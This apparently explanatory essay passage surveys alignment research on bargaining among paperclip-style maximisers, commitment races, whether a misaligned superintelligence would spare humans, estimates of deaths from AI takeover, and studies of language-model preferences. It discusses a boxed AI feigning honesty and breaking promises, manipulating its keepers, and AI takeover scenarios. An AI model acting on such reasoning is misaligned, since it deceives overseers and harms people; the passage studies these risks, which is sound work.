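A and B can repair the merger by specifying the division itself, requiring the new agent to use 60% of all matter for paperclips. They can also use a lottery, in which the new agent first draws a random number that commits it to making only paperclips, with probability 0.6, or only thumbtacks, with probability 0.4. A then expects 600 paperclips and B expects 400 thumbtacks. Because each agent's utility is linear in the number of items it wants, both value the lottery exactly as much as the division.

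Another repair is a formula in which each extra item counts for less. For example, the agent could maximise

0.6 × log(paperclips) + 0.4 × log(thumbtacks).

With matter for 1,000 items, this is highest at exactly 600 paperclips and 400 thumbtacks. But it makes the merged agent more cautious than either of the agents that built it. Suppose the merged agent could take a gamble with an even chance of tripling all production or cutting it to a tenth. The gamble would multiply production by 1.55 on average, so A and B would both want the merged agent to accept. It would refuse, because on a logarithmic scale cutting production to a tenth is a bigger change than tripling it. Critch suggests a much smaller adjustment to the original utility functions, with just enough curvature to single out one policy.

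### When the agents believe different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties have the same beliefs. Critch's main result covers parties with different beliefs, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents it with an example about cake.

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

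A robot with fixed weights can't follow that policy. If Alice's utility has more than two-thirds of the weight, she gets the cake whatever its colour. If her utility has less than one-third, Bob gets it. In between, the robot splits it. In his message, Dai had proposed averaging the agents' beliefs as well as their utilities. With equal weights, such a robot would assign red and green equal probability and split the cake, leaving Alice and Bob with 20 each.

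Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy has to judge each party's utility by that party's own beliefs, and that the weights have to change as the machine learns more:

a party's current weight is proportional to its starting weight × the probability that its beliefs gave to what the machine has observed.

In the cake example, when the robot sees red, the equal starting weights become 90% for Alice and 10% for Bob, so Alice gets the cake. The rule resembles the standard way of updating beliefs on evidence, but it changes whose goal the machine serves.

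Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the merged agent will soon learn whether some physical theory is true. A is 80% sure that it is, and B is 80% sure that it isn't. If the theory turns out to be false, A's weight falls to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and B's to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. B now has 73% of the total, and because the two products use the same amount of matter, the merged agent makes only thumbtacks. If the theory is true, it makes only paperclips. Beforehand, each expects to get everything with probability 0.8, so both prefer this to a 60–40 division, even though they can't both be right and one of them will get nothing.

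This requires each party to know what the other believes and still not change its mind. Critch calls that unrealistic when one party knows the other has seen evidence it hasn't. That party should then learn from the other's beliefs, and might even give up some weight in exchange for the evidence. Two superintelligences that had shared all their evidence would keep betting only if they had started from different assumptions about the world.

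### Lies and threats

A merger depends on each side knowing what it is merging with. An agent can send its source code, but the code may be fake, and a more capable agent can make a more convincing fake. Building the new agent together avoids that problem, but each side must still be sure that the other has handed over everything. A copy of the paperclip maximiser could hide with a few factories and attack the merged agent later. If the merged agent is to be smarter than both of its makers, they must also verify a mind whose decisions they can't predict, the same difficulty that arises in the theory of tiling agents.

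A merger can be worth accepting even if the other agent might cheat. If A has a probability c of cheating and leaving B with nothing, a merger that promises B 0.4 is worth 0.4 × (1 − c), compared with 0.32 from war. B should accept as long as c is below 20%. The more destructive the war would be, the more risk of cheating an agent should tolerate.

But a deal that depends on what each side could do in a war also gives both sides a reason to prepare for one. Suppose B rigs its territory with explosives that would destroy half of A's winnings if B lost. A's expectation from war falls from 0.48 to 0.24, while B's stays at 0.32. If they share the savings from peace equally, A's share of the universe drops from 0.58 to 0.46, even though B never uses the explosives. A has the same incentive to rig its own territory, so they may waste resources on an arms race before they make a deal. Critch notes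 that a party could also exaggerate how well it would do without an agreement.

### Races to commit first

An agent can get a better deal by making itself unable to accept a worse one. If A irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets 0.67, B gets 0.33 by giving in and 0.32 by fighting, so it gives in. B could have done the same to A by committing first to a share of 0.51. If both commit before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to 1.18, so they go to war.

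Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that commitment races could be a serious danger for advanced AI. He describes agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about, as both "bullies" and "cowards". They make threats when threats are likely to work, and they give in to believable ones. He compares the problem to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both do it at once.

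An agent commits "first" if it commits before it learns about the other's commitment, even if the other committed at an earlier time. An agent that studies its rival before deciding may find that the rival is already committed, and then its best option is to submit. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows little, although both would do better if they thought for longer.

The commitments can cause a war even if they aren't greedy. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for.

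To see how these can conflict, imagine that A and B meet over two planets, and that a war would destroy both. The first planet can yield only 50 thumbtacks. The second can yield 100 paperclips, 50 thumbtacks or any mix in between.

| Rule | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Use of the second planet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | 100 | 50 | All paperclips |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 67 | 67 | Two-thirds paperclips, one-third thumbtacks |

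If A has committed to Nash's rule and B to the other rule, they disagree over a third of one planet. Each treats the other's demand as bullying, so they lose both planets.

Kokotajlo argues that even superintelligences might not avoid such a disaster, because waiting to commit is a disadvantage and they might commit before they were wise enough to foresee it. He also doubts that the rarity of such disasters among humans is much comfort, since people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do it by changing its code. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

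The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised claim is only that the method might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. That would still help in the example of the two planets, where the overlap is small, but the problem remains open.

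### Three maximisers

With more than two agents, a deal that is better than war for everyone may still fail. Suppose a stapler maximiser, C, joins A and B, and any two of them would be certain to defeat the third, but the fight would destroy 10% of everything.

If A, B and C agree to take a third each, A and B could do better by attacking C, which would leave them 0.9 to share, or 0.45 each. No other division is safe either, because some pair always holds two-thirds or less and could raise that to 0.9 by attacking the third. The alliance between A and B is also insecure, because before the attack C could offer B 0.5 to change sides and keep 0.4 for itself, and A could then make C a better offer.

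A permanent merger would end the bidding. If A and B merge before C can make an offer, neither can desert the other, and together they can defeat C. Each agent therefore has a reason to merge quickly with whichever partner it can find. This is another kind of commitment race, and agents that hurry have less time to check for hidden copies or badly chosen weights.

Weak members of an alliance are especially at risk of losing their share if their power is likely to fall further, because their partners can't credibly promise to keep sharing with them. A merger protects them only if it locks in their share, and the earlier example of the alliance that came to hate paperclips shows that a merged goal can still change.

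### If humans are not a party to the bargain

Yudkowsky expects such agreements to leave humans out. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He argues that they would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humans, partly because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

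The bargaining range suggests a further reason, since it is only as wide as the losses that a deal prevents. If A and B would lose a billionth of what they have in a war against humans, they would give up at most a billionth to avoid it. That could still be a lot of matter for humans if A and B controlled many galaxies. But humans would have to get the promise and then rely on it while A and B grew stronger, which is the position in which Fearon's declining state decides to fight.

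Peace between maximisers would therefore not necessarily help anyone else. A universe split 60–40 between paperclips and thumbtacks has no more room for people than one full of paperclips. A war might delay that outcome, but it would probably kill the humans living where it was fought.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* is more hopeful, arguing that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict or indifference. That is plausible while each side has something to offer or can do the other serious harm. Humans may be in this position with early AIs, but indifference would not protect them from an agent that wanted to use the matter they live on. *AI Rights for Human Safety* relies on trade to keep the peace between humans and AIs, but one of its authors concedes that conditions could change so that no trade would benefit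 both sides.

Humans could do well without taking part in the bargaining if one of the agents wanted what they want. An AI that cared about people would bargain for their welfare as the paperclip maximiser bargains for paperclips. If it replaced B in the original example, with the same 40% chance of winning, it would accept no less than 32% of everything and might get about 40%.

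## Would a maximiser leave humans alive?

A pure paperclip maximiser places no value on humans, so it would leave them alive only if that led to more paperclips. A powerful AI with many goals might also care about people a little, which might be enough for it to spare them if doing so barely interfered with its other goals. People often confuse these two cases, but kindness could save humans only in the second. Either AI might spare them in exchange for something that furthers its goals.

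### The price of a little sunlight

Some people who want faster AI development argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky works out what sparing it would cost. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure that physicists call a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a hole. Earth's radius R is about 6.4 million metres and its distance d from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so the share of sunlight that passes through the hole is

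πR² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or a little under half a billionth.

The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of that is $77. He could easily afford to send $77 to anyone who asked, but he doesn't. Yudkowsky's point is that people spend money on things they want, and being rich doesn't make them want any particular thing. He doesn't claim that Arnault has never done any good. A paperclip maximiser that could make 10²⁰ paperclips a second with all the sunlight would make 45 billion fewer a second if it left the hole, and would get nothing in return.

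Even if the AI does care about people, the size of the solar system hardly matters, because the AI could keep them alive in a much smaller one. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

An indifferent AI could have reasons besides sunlight not to leave people alone. Living things contain energy, which it would collect if that were worth the effort, no matter how much energy there was elsewhere. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a rival. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it.

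### What comparative advantage promises

Perhaps humans could trade for their sunlight. People who expect this often cite the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. It shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
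| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania, but its lead is bigger in buns. If they trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country gets the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wanted with less work than if it had made them all itself.

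The law compares trading with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) explains that it assumes each side owns itself and is free to refuse. In the example, trade saves Freedonia one hour. If conquering Sylvania and using its land would save two hours, even after accounting for the war, Freedonia would do better to invade. Yudkowsky gives two real examples: Europeans in America, who could have profited by trading with the people who lived there but could also take their land, and horses, which were sent to glue factories once people had cars. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that the law never applied to the horses, because they had never agreed to trade with their owners and couldn't opt out.

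Even a superintelligence that respected property might leave people unable to feed themselves. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out that the law of comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides share the gains, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* warns that the market price of labour could fall below what people need to live on. Suppose a hectare of land can feed one person, whose work produces 1,000 paperclips a year, while machines on the same hectare would produce a million. A maximiser might still hire the person, but it would pay at most 1,000 paperclips a year, and the person could not outbid it for the hectare on that wage. People who already owned land could live off it for as long as the maximiser respected their ownership, which a pure maximiser would do only while seizing the land would leave it with fewer paperclips.

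Human labour may not be worth much either. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. If so, an AI with enough skill could use the matter in a worker to build something that worked better and needed no wages.

### A promise from inside a box

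Humans would have more to offer before they let the AI out. Suppose they hold the only key to a maximiser's isolated computer, and offer to release it if it promises them half of the reachable universe. The maximiser gets nothing if it stays inside, so both sides would gain if it kept its word. Soares argued in 2022 that such a deal would almost certainly fail, even with a maximiser that follows logical decision theory. Such an agent cooperates only when the other side's choice depends on its own.

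Soares considers the point when the maximiser, long since in control, is due to hand over the half of the universe it promised humans for releasing it. The maximiser considers whether they would have kept it locked up if it were going to break its promise. If they were only guessing when they released it, they would have released it anyway, so it keeps everything. Soares imagines people who look through the AI's code, don't fully understand it, and put the chance that it will keep its promise at 50%. An even chance of half the universe is worth a quarter of it, which may sound better than anything the next AI would offer. But by the same reasoning they would release a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips as an honest one.

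How well humans would have to judge depends on how much they ask for. Let a be the probability that they judge an AI correctly, whether it is honest or treacherous, and suppose they never release an AI they distrust. If they ask for half the universe, the two kinds of AI can expect these shares:

- Honest: a × ½
- Treacherous: 1 − a

The AI does better by being honest only if a is above two-thirds. If humans ask for just 1% of the universe, a only has to be slightly above one-half. Even that may be hard to achieve, because humans would be predicting a choice in the distant future. As in the one-off deal over substance S, a treacherous AI would try to pass for an honest one. If humans couldn't tell the two apart at all, a would be exactly one-half, and the AI wouldn't do better by being honest, however little humans asked for.

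Soares grants that a maximiser that wanted the deal would have reason to make its mind easy to read, but it would have more reason to make its mind only seem so. Even if humans could inspect its mind perfectly, they would have to specify what they wanted done with their half in terms the AI's concepts could capture, and a mistake there would be outer misalignment again. If another laboratory were about to release an AI, the maximiser might instead make a deal with that AI in which it gave up less.

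Soares argues that anyone who could solve all this could build an AI that helped people without a bargain. He illustrates this with a simpler scheme. Humans keep the maximiser switched off unless it gives them a design for a friendly AI that they can verify, and the friendly AI then uses 0.1% of the universe for paperclips. The scheme shows that the difficult part is checking the design, which offering the maximiser a share doesn't make easier. It doesn't quite show that the bargain is pointless, since checking a design can be much easier than inventing one. Soares also doubts that it would get this far. He expects that the AI would manipulate its keepers, or that some organisation worried about its competitors would release it without asking for anything in return.

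### A trillionth of kindness

None of this gives a pure maximiser much reason to spare anyone. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped design FairBot, argued with Soares online about whether a real AI would be completely indifferent to humans.

Christiano used "kindness" to mean only spending some resources to help weak, existing creatures get what they want. He thought humans collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources this way. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He saw no basis for such confidence, because humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, spend at least a million times that share.

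One example is weak evidence, and it is even weaker if we picked it because it is true of us. Humans liking ice cream is not a good reason to think AIs probably will too, because we would have picked ice cream only because we like it. Christiano argued that kindness is different, because any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will spare it, whatever else that species likes.

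He also gave reasons why an AI might end up slightly kind. A mind with many untidy preferences is more likely to have a kind one among them, and training puts almost no pressure on an AI to lose a preference that takes up a trillionth of its resources. AIs also learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and developers reward them for behaving kindly. He agreed that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if it trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

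Soares answered that there are many ways to care about what weak creatures want, and most of them would not be good for us. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful wishers survived. It would also have to decide whether to satisfy a baby's present wishes or make the baby grow up first. Soares doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that if humans met a young alien species, they would try to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than simply give them what they wanted.

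Christiano replied that when ordinary people try to help someone and find that the person hates it, they try something else. An AI could notice that humans don't want to die without working out what they would want after ideal reflection. That seems right about any AI whose kindness consists of respect for what existing people want, but it doesn't show that an AI's kindness would take this form. Another participant thought an AI might prefer to create minds it liked better than the ones that already exist.

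The exchange persuaded Soares that there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an arbitrary unfriendly AI would keep people alive and reshape them to suit itself. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky still answered the title question of *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters." They warn there against treating niceness as a single scale, on which an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time would be 95% nice.

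Yudkowsky argues that if training leaves an AI with a hundred preferences, at least one will probably be open-ended, and that one is enough to make it want all the sunlight. Christiano's hope that people would survive requires only one of the hundred to be kind. Both could be right about the same AI, and people's survival would then depend on how it weighed the open-ended preference against the kind one.

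### Slight concern and slight spending

Sparing people may set an AI back mainly by delaying it. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates that an AI could move everyone into shelters before its industry ruined the planet, and that this would probably delay it by less than a month. Because the universe is expanding, an AI that sets out into space later can reach slightly less of it. Greenblatt estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of everything it could ever have. It would lose more by preserving Earth itself, though probably still less than a billionth.

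One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a billionth could still be an entire galaxy. The reader compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. Such a shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. The merged agent that gave paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4 made no thumbtacks for the same reason.

Suppose an AI gives human welfare a weight of w and paperclips a weight of 1 − w. If its utility is linear in both and paperclips make better use of each bit of matter, humans get nothing. If it maximises

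(1 − w) × log(paperclips) + w × log(resources for humans),

it gives humans exactly the fraction w of everything. With w at a billionth, that could be the whole galaxy. So two AIs that care about people equally little, in the sense of having the same w, can treat them in completely different ways.

Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up a small fraction of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He agreed that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged might not spare anyone. But people often care about more than that, and even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. This answers the charge that his reasoning was mistaken, but it doesn't settle which kind of caring an AI would have.

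A strong objection to killing may not be enough either. A reader on Redwood Research's site imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as much utility as it gains from eight million stars, so it would never kill them all just to get the Sun. But it would if sparing them meant losing a galaxy of about a hundred billion stars.

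### An offer from humans who won

Even a pure maximiser might spare people if it got more of what it maximises in return. Rolf Nelson (2007), in *Non-technical Introduction to the AI Deterrence Problem* and other blog posts, proposed that this reward could come from a world in which humans had built a friendly AI.

In his example, Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI. One of them will succeed and the other will build a reward-seeker by mistake, but nobody can tell which is which, so they toss a coin for the job. Before the toss, Alice publicly promises that if she wins and builds a friendly AI, it will create the reward-seeker Bob would have built and place it in a simulation in which Bob seems to have won. The friendly AI will cut off the reward unless the reward-seeker leaves the simulated people a reasonable amount of freedom.

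Suppose Bob wins and builds the reward-seeker. It can't tell whether it is in the real world or in Alice's simulation. If it takes over completely, it gets a reward of 1 in the real world and 0 in the simulation. If it leaves people alone, it gets 0.999 in both. It should therefore leave people alone if it thinks the chance that it is in the simulation is more than one in a thousand.

Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but was worth attempting. The AI might destroy the world before it considered that it could be in a simulation. Its makers might have programmed it to assume that its world is real, or its goal might refer only to things outside any simulation. It might also have a rule against letting anyone manipulate it with rewards or punishments. Nelson's plan would require humans to use no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources after they had won.

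The idea also appears in *Message to Any Future AI*, which Alexey Turchin addresses to the machine. The most detailed version is David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Matolcsi proposes that if humans build a friendly superintelligence and settle much of the universe, they should run many simulations of societies that are about to create powerful AI. When an AI takes over inside a simulation, the humans watch what it does and reward it if it prevents the creation of other dangerous AIs and changes its own code so that it and its successors will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real.

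An AI that does so receives ten planets in the real universe. One that doesn't can expect at best a server to run on. (Matolcsi does not want to torture anyone, and argues that because most AIs would be glad of the chance to win planets, this is an offer and not a threat.) For a paperclip maximiser, the deal costs one planet if its world is real and brings in ten if it isn't. If p is the probability that it is in a simulation, it should accept when

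10p > 1 − p,

which means when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose humans succeed in one world in five, and each successful world runs one simulation. For every four AIs that really take over, there is then one simulated AI in what looks like the same position, so p is 20%. By accepting, the maximiser expects to gain 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 planets.

Matolcsi describes this as basically acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can each predict what the other would do. Humans who won give up planets, and in return an AI in another world spares the humans who lost. The simulations make the trade easier to accept because an AI that follows causal decision theory can take part. If it is in a simulation, sparing people causes it to receive the planets.

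Ten planets may not be enough. If delay could lose a patient maximiser a galaxy, the successful world in this example would have to give up more than four galaxies to make up for the four worlds where AIs spared people. That would still be only a few billionths of what the winners owned. The AI would also have to bind its successors for a billion years, so it would need to solve the problem of tiling agents early on.

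Soares raised three objections in comments that Matolcsi quotes. One is that the winners may be far too rare. People might give humans a 20% chance of success only because they don't know whether a nearly settled outcome is good or bad, just as they might give even odds on a coin that has already landed. Humans could then succeed in far fewer than 20% of worlds. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, humans would succeed in only one world in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². To compensate AIs for sparing one planet in each of the other worlds, the winners would need about that many planets, and Soares doubted that all their matter would be enough to secure even one star for the losers.

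Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad. He adds that an AI could also consider worlds that branched off 200 years ago, when much less was settled. An updateless AI might even accept the deal based on the odds it would have given before it learned the actual situation, just as it pays in counterfactual mugging.

Soares also argued that the winners wouldn't know what to offer other AIs, because those AIs might want giant gold obelisks instead of paperclips. This objection doesn't apply to the simulations, because the AI inside a simulation can show what it wants by how it uses its ten planets.

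His remaining objection was that the winners might have better uses for their resources. Matolcsi admits that this is a bad deal for anyone who wants to maximise total happiness across all worlds. He wants it anyway, because he doesn't want an AI to kill his friends and their children, and he says he would put a lot of his own resources into it. A few people in the future who felt the same and were free to act on it might be enough. But they would have to give up the resources after they had won, when doing so could no longer affect their own survival. An AI that doubted they would keep the promise would have less reason to spare anyone.

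### How many people would die

Based on considerations like these, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs had already taken effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He counts it as death if an AI rewires someone's brain so thoroughly that they become a different person. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

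| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry that makes Earth unlivable | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| AIs that want to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover apply only if industry has not already caused extinction. In the 75% of cases where humanity survives, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, so the overall expected death toll is about 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51 of the population.

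The estimate for industry depends on the AIs' reasons to spare people. Greenblatt thought it 85% likely that they would have at least a slight reason, either because they cared about people or because someone would compensate them. But he saw about a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough, because the AIs might be too impatient to accept a delay, might be racing each other, or might never get round to something so unimportant to them. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AIs would have a slight reason to spare people and that it would be enough. He then adjusted for the chance that AIs care about people much more than slightly.

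In later comments, Greenblatt was a little less optimistic. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would give them reason to do so, provided they care about such trades and nobody offers more for something else. Most of the hope therefore depends on trading partners nobody has observed, such as aliens or humans in other worlds. Some of them might offer more for frozen specimens or a well-run zoo than for free people on Earth. The reader who imagined the AI with 1,000 units per star gave 1% to kindness, 1% to trade with other human worlds, and 5–10% to trade with aliens.

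John Clark Levin, in a 2026 reply, expects about 89% of people to die if AIs take over. He thinks either few people would die or nearly all would, because humans would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil. They would either win early or lose the armies, hospitals and power grids that keep everyone else alive. He compares this with plane accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the people on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh gains and losses as carefully as the one Greenblatt describes, since today's models often seem to defy people when they have lapsed into something more like delusion.

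The comparison with plane crashes is loose, but Levin's point about resistance is good. Greenblatt's AIs can be gentle because they already have all the power, and an AI still fighting for power might not be able to do the same. But an AI that could gain control slowly, without alarming anyone, might not need to kill people along the way. Greenblatt also observes that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, often because avoiding bloodshed is the plotters' best strategy, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to AIs.

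Even if humans survived, they would not regain control of the future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an outcome in which a superintelligence keeps humanity alive and looks after it as well as humanity's share of resources allows. People could still make their own decisions, much as they do now within the laws of physics. Greenblatt expects that even without extinction, a takeover would probably make the long-run future much worse, because AIs would decide what happened to the rest of the universe.

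## Do today's AI systems resemble the maximiser?

A paperclip maximiser wants paperclips because the story gives it that utility function, but nobody gives a language model a utility function. Its developers train a network to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic test. At each step, an algorithm makes small changes to billions of numbers in the network, and the developers can't read a goal from any of them. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to its case that AI could cause human extinction, calls such systems "grown" rather than designed.

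Training a network to predict text does little to make it a maximiser. The network scores well by guessing the next word, not by changing the world to make that word easier to guess, and it learns to continue an advertisement for paperclips as readily as a complaint about them. Rewarding it for finishing tasks makes it more like the agent in the stories. But the reward only determines which behaviour the algorithm strengthens, and the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin showed that the same reward can fit more than one goal.

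Researchers therefore have to infer a model's goals from its answers and actions. In the stories, the agent has consistent preferences, pursues them steadily, never has enough, and overcomes anyone in its way. A trained model might have some of these traits and not others.

### How consistent are a model's preferences?

An agent that prefers a parrot to a dog, a dog to a cat and a cat to a parrot has no utility function, because no three numbers could rank the pets that way. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such circular preferences in 23 language models. They assembled 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, including "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and made it choose one.

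Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve, with an average μ and a variance σ². The chance that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If x averages one point more than y and each has a variance of one half, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

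Utilities of this kind predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. A model that answered at random would contradict itself, as in the example of the pets, on a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so on fewer than 1%. They also came closer to valuing a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at the average utility of its possible results. And they valued some situations as means to a good result. If one situation led to a good result 70% of the time and another 20%, larger models' utilities for the two matched those odds more closely.

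This supports the assumption that a trained network can have something like a utility function even though nobody wrote one. But the method makes models look somewhat more consistent than they are. The researchers presented each pair of options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent. The models also only said what they would choose. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities predicted answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time, whereas a maximiser would always name it.

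Having a utility function also doesn't make an agent single-minded, since a person who cares about family, music and honesty could have one. The models' preferences covered many kinds of outcomes, and some were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

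These preferences also differed from the paperclip maximiser's in how they counted quantities. For a number N of some good, such as lives saved, a curve of the form

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

often fitted the models' choices very well. On this curve, going from 100 to 1,000 adds no more utility than going from 10 to 100 did. For a paperclip maximiser, the second step would add ten times as much. More is still always better on the logarithmic curve, so an agent with such preferences would never have enough. But if it cared about several things in this way, it would share its resources among them, as the merged agent did when its formula used logarithms.

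The models also lacked the maximiser's perfect patience. Mazeika and colleagues asked them to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of a delayed reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose an agent values $1.10 in a month the same as $1 now. If it discounts at that constant rate, it values a dollar in five years at about a third of a cent. If it discounts hyperbolically, it values that dollar at about 14 cents. So GPT-4o gave the distant future more weight than an agent with a constant rate would, but much less than a paperclip maximiser would.

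The results on instrumental goals were mixed. Larger models generally had stronger preferences against outcomes that would give an AI power through force, although some capable models were exceptions. The same trend appeared for futures in which a model's own strongest preferences had reversed. Bostrom's argument about protecting final goals predicts this second result, but the many stories in the models' training text about AIs that resist change might also explain it. Mazeika and colleagues stress that they did not find models actively resisting changes to their values.

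More capable models had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text. The similarity is a reason not to treat a trained model's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Gallow made that assumption only for the sake of argument.

### Losing the balance

A designer who doesn't want an agent to pursue a goal without limit can ask it to keep several things in balance. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could do this over many steps. In some tasks, a model had to hold one or more quantities near a target, much as a body regulates its temperature. In others, it had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, or divide its effort between goals with diminishing returns.

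Dividing the effort is usually the right answer to the last kind of task. Suppose a model has 100 units of effort, and its score for each of two goals is the square root of the effort it puts into that goal. An equal split scores about 7.07 on each goal, or 14.1 in total, while putting all the effort into one goal scores 10.

The first version of the paper reports on two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each of which attempted every task ten times for 100 steps. The models clearly understood the goals and often behaved sensibly for many steps. But in some runs they later ignored the target and kept increasing a quantity, and in others they dropped all but one of their goals and maximised that one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that confusion alone doesn't explain these failures, because they followed a consistent pattern that resembled a runaway optimiser.

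The models followed explicit limits at first but later stopped, which suggests that giving an agent a limited goal may not be enough to keep its behaviour limited. However, a real maximiser of the stated score would have kept the balance, because abandoning it lost points. Some models also began imitating their own earlier moves, and a model that copies "increase" from one step to the next can look as if it is seeking more even if it has no goal. The tasks were too simple to test whether a model would plan ahead or resist interference.

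### Steady errors and scattered ones

A maximiser with the wrong goal fails in the same direction every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true of language models. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely its results scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence. For example, three machines might each have an order for 100 paperclips a day:

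| Output on two days | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 105 and 115 | 100 | 25 | 0.2 |
| 80 and 120 | 0 | 400 | 1 |

The first machine behaves as if it had a different order. The last has no consistent aim that would explain its mistakes.

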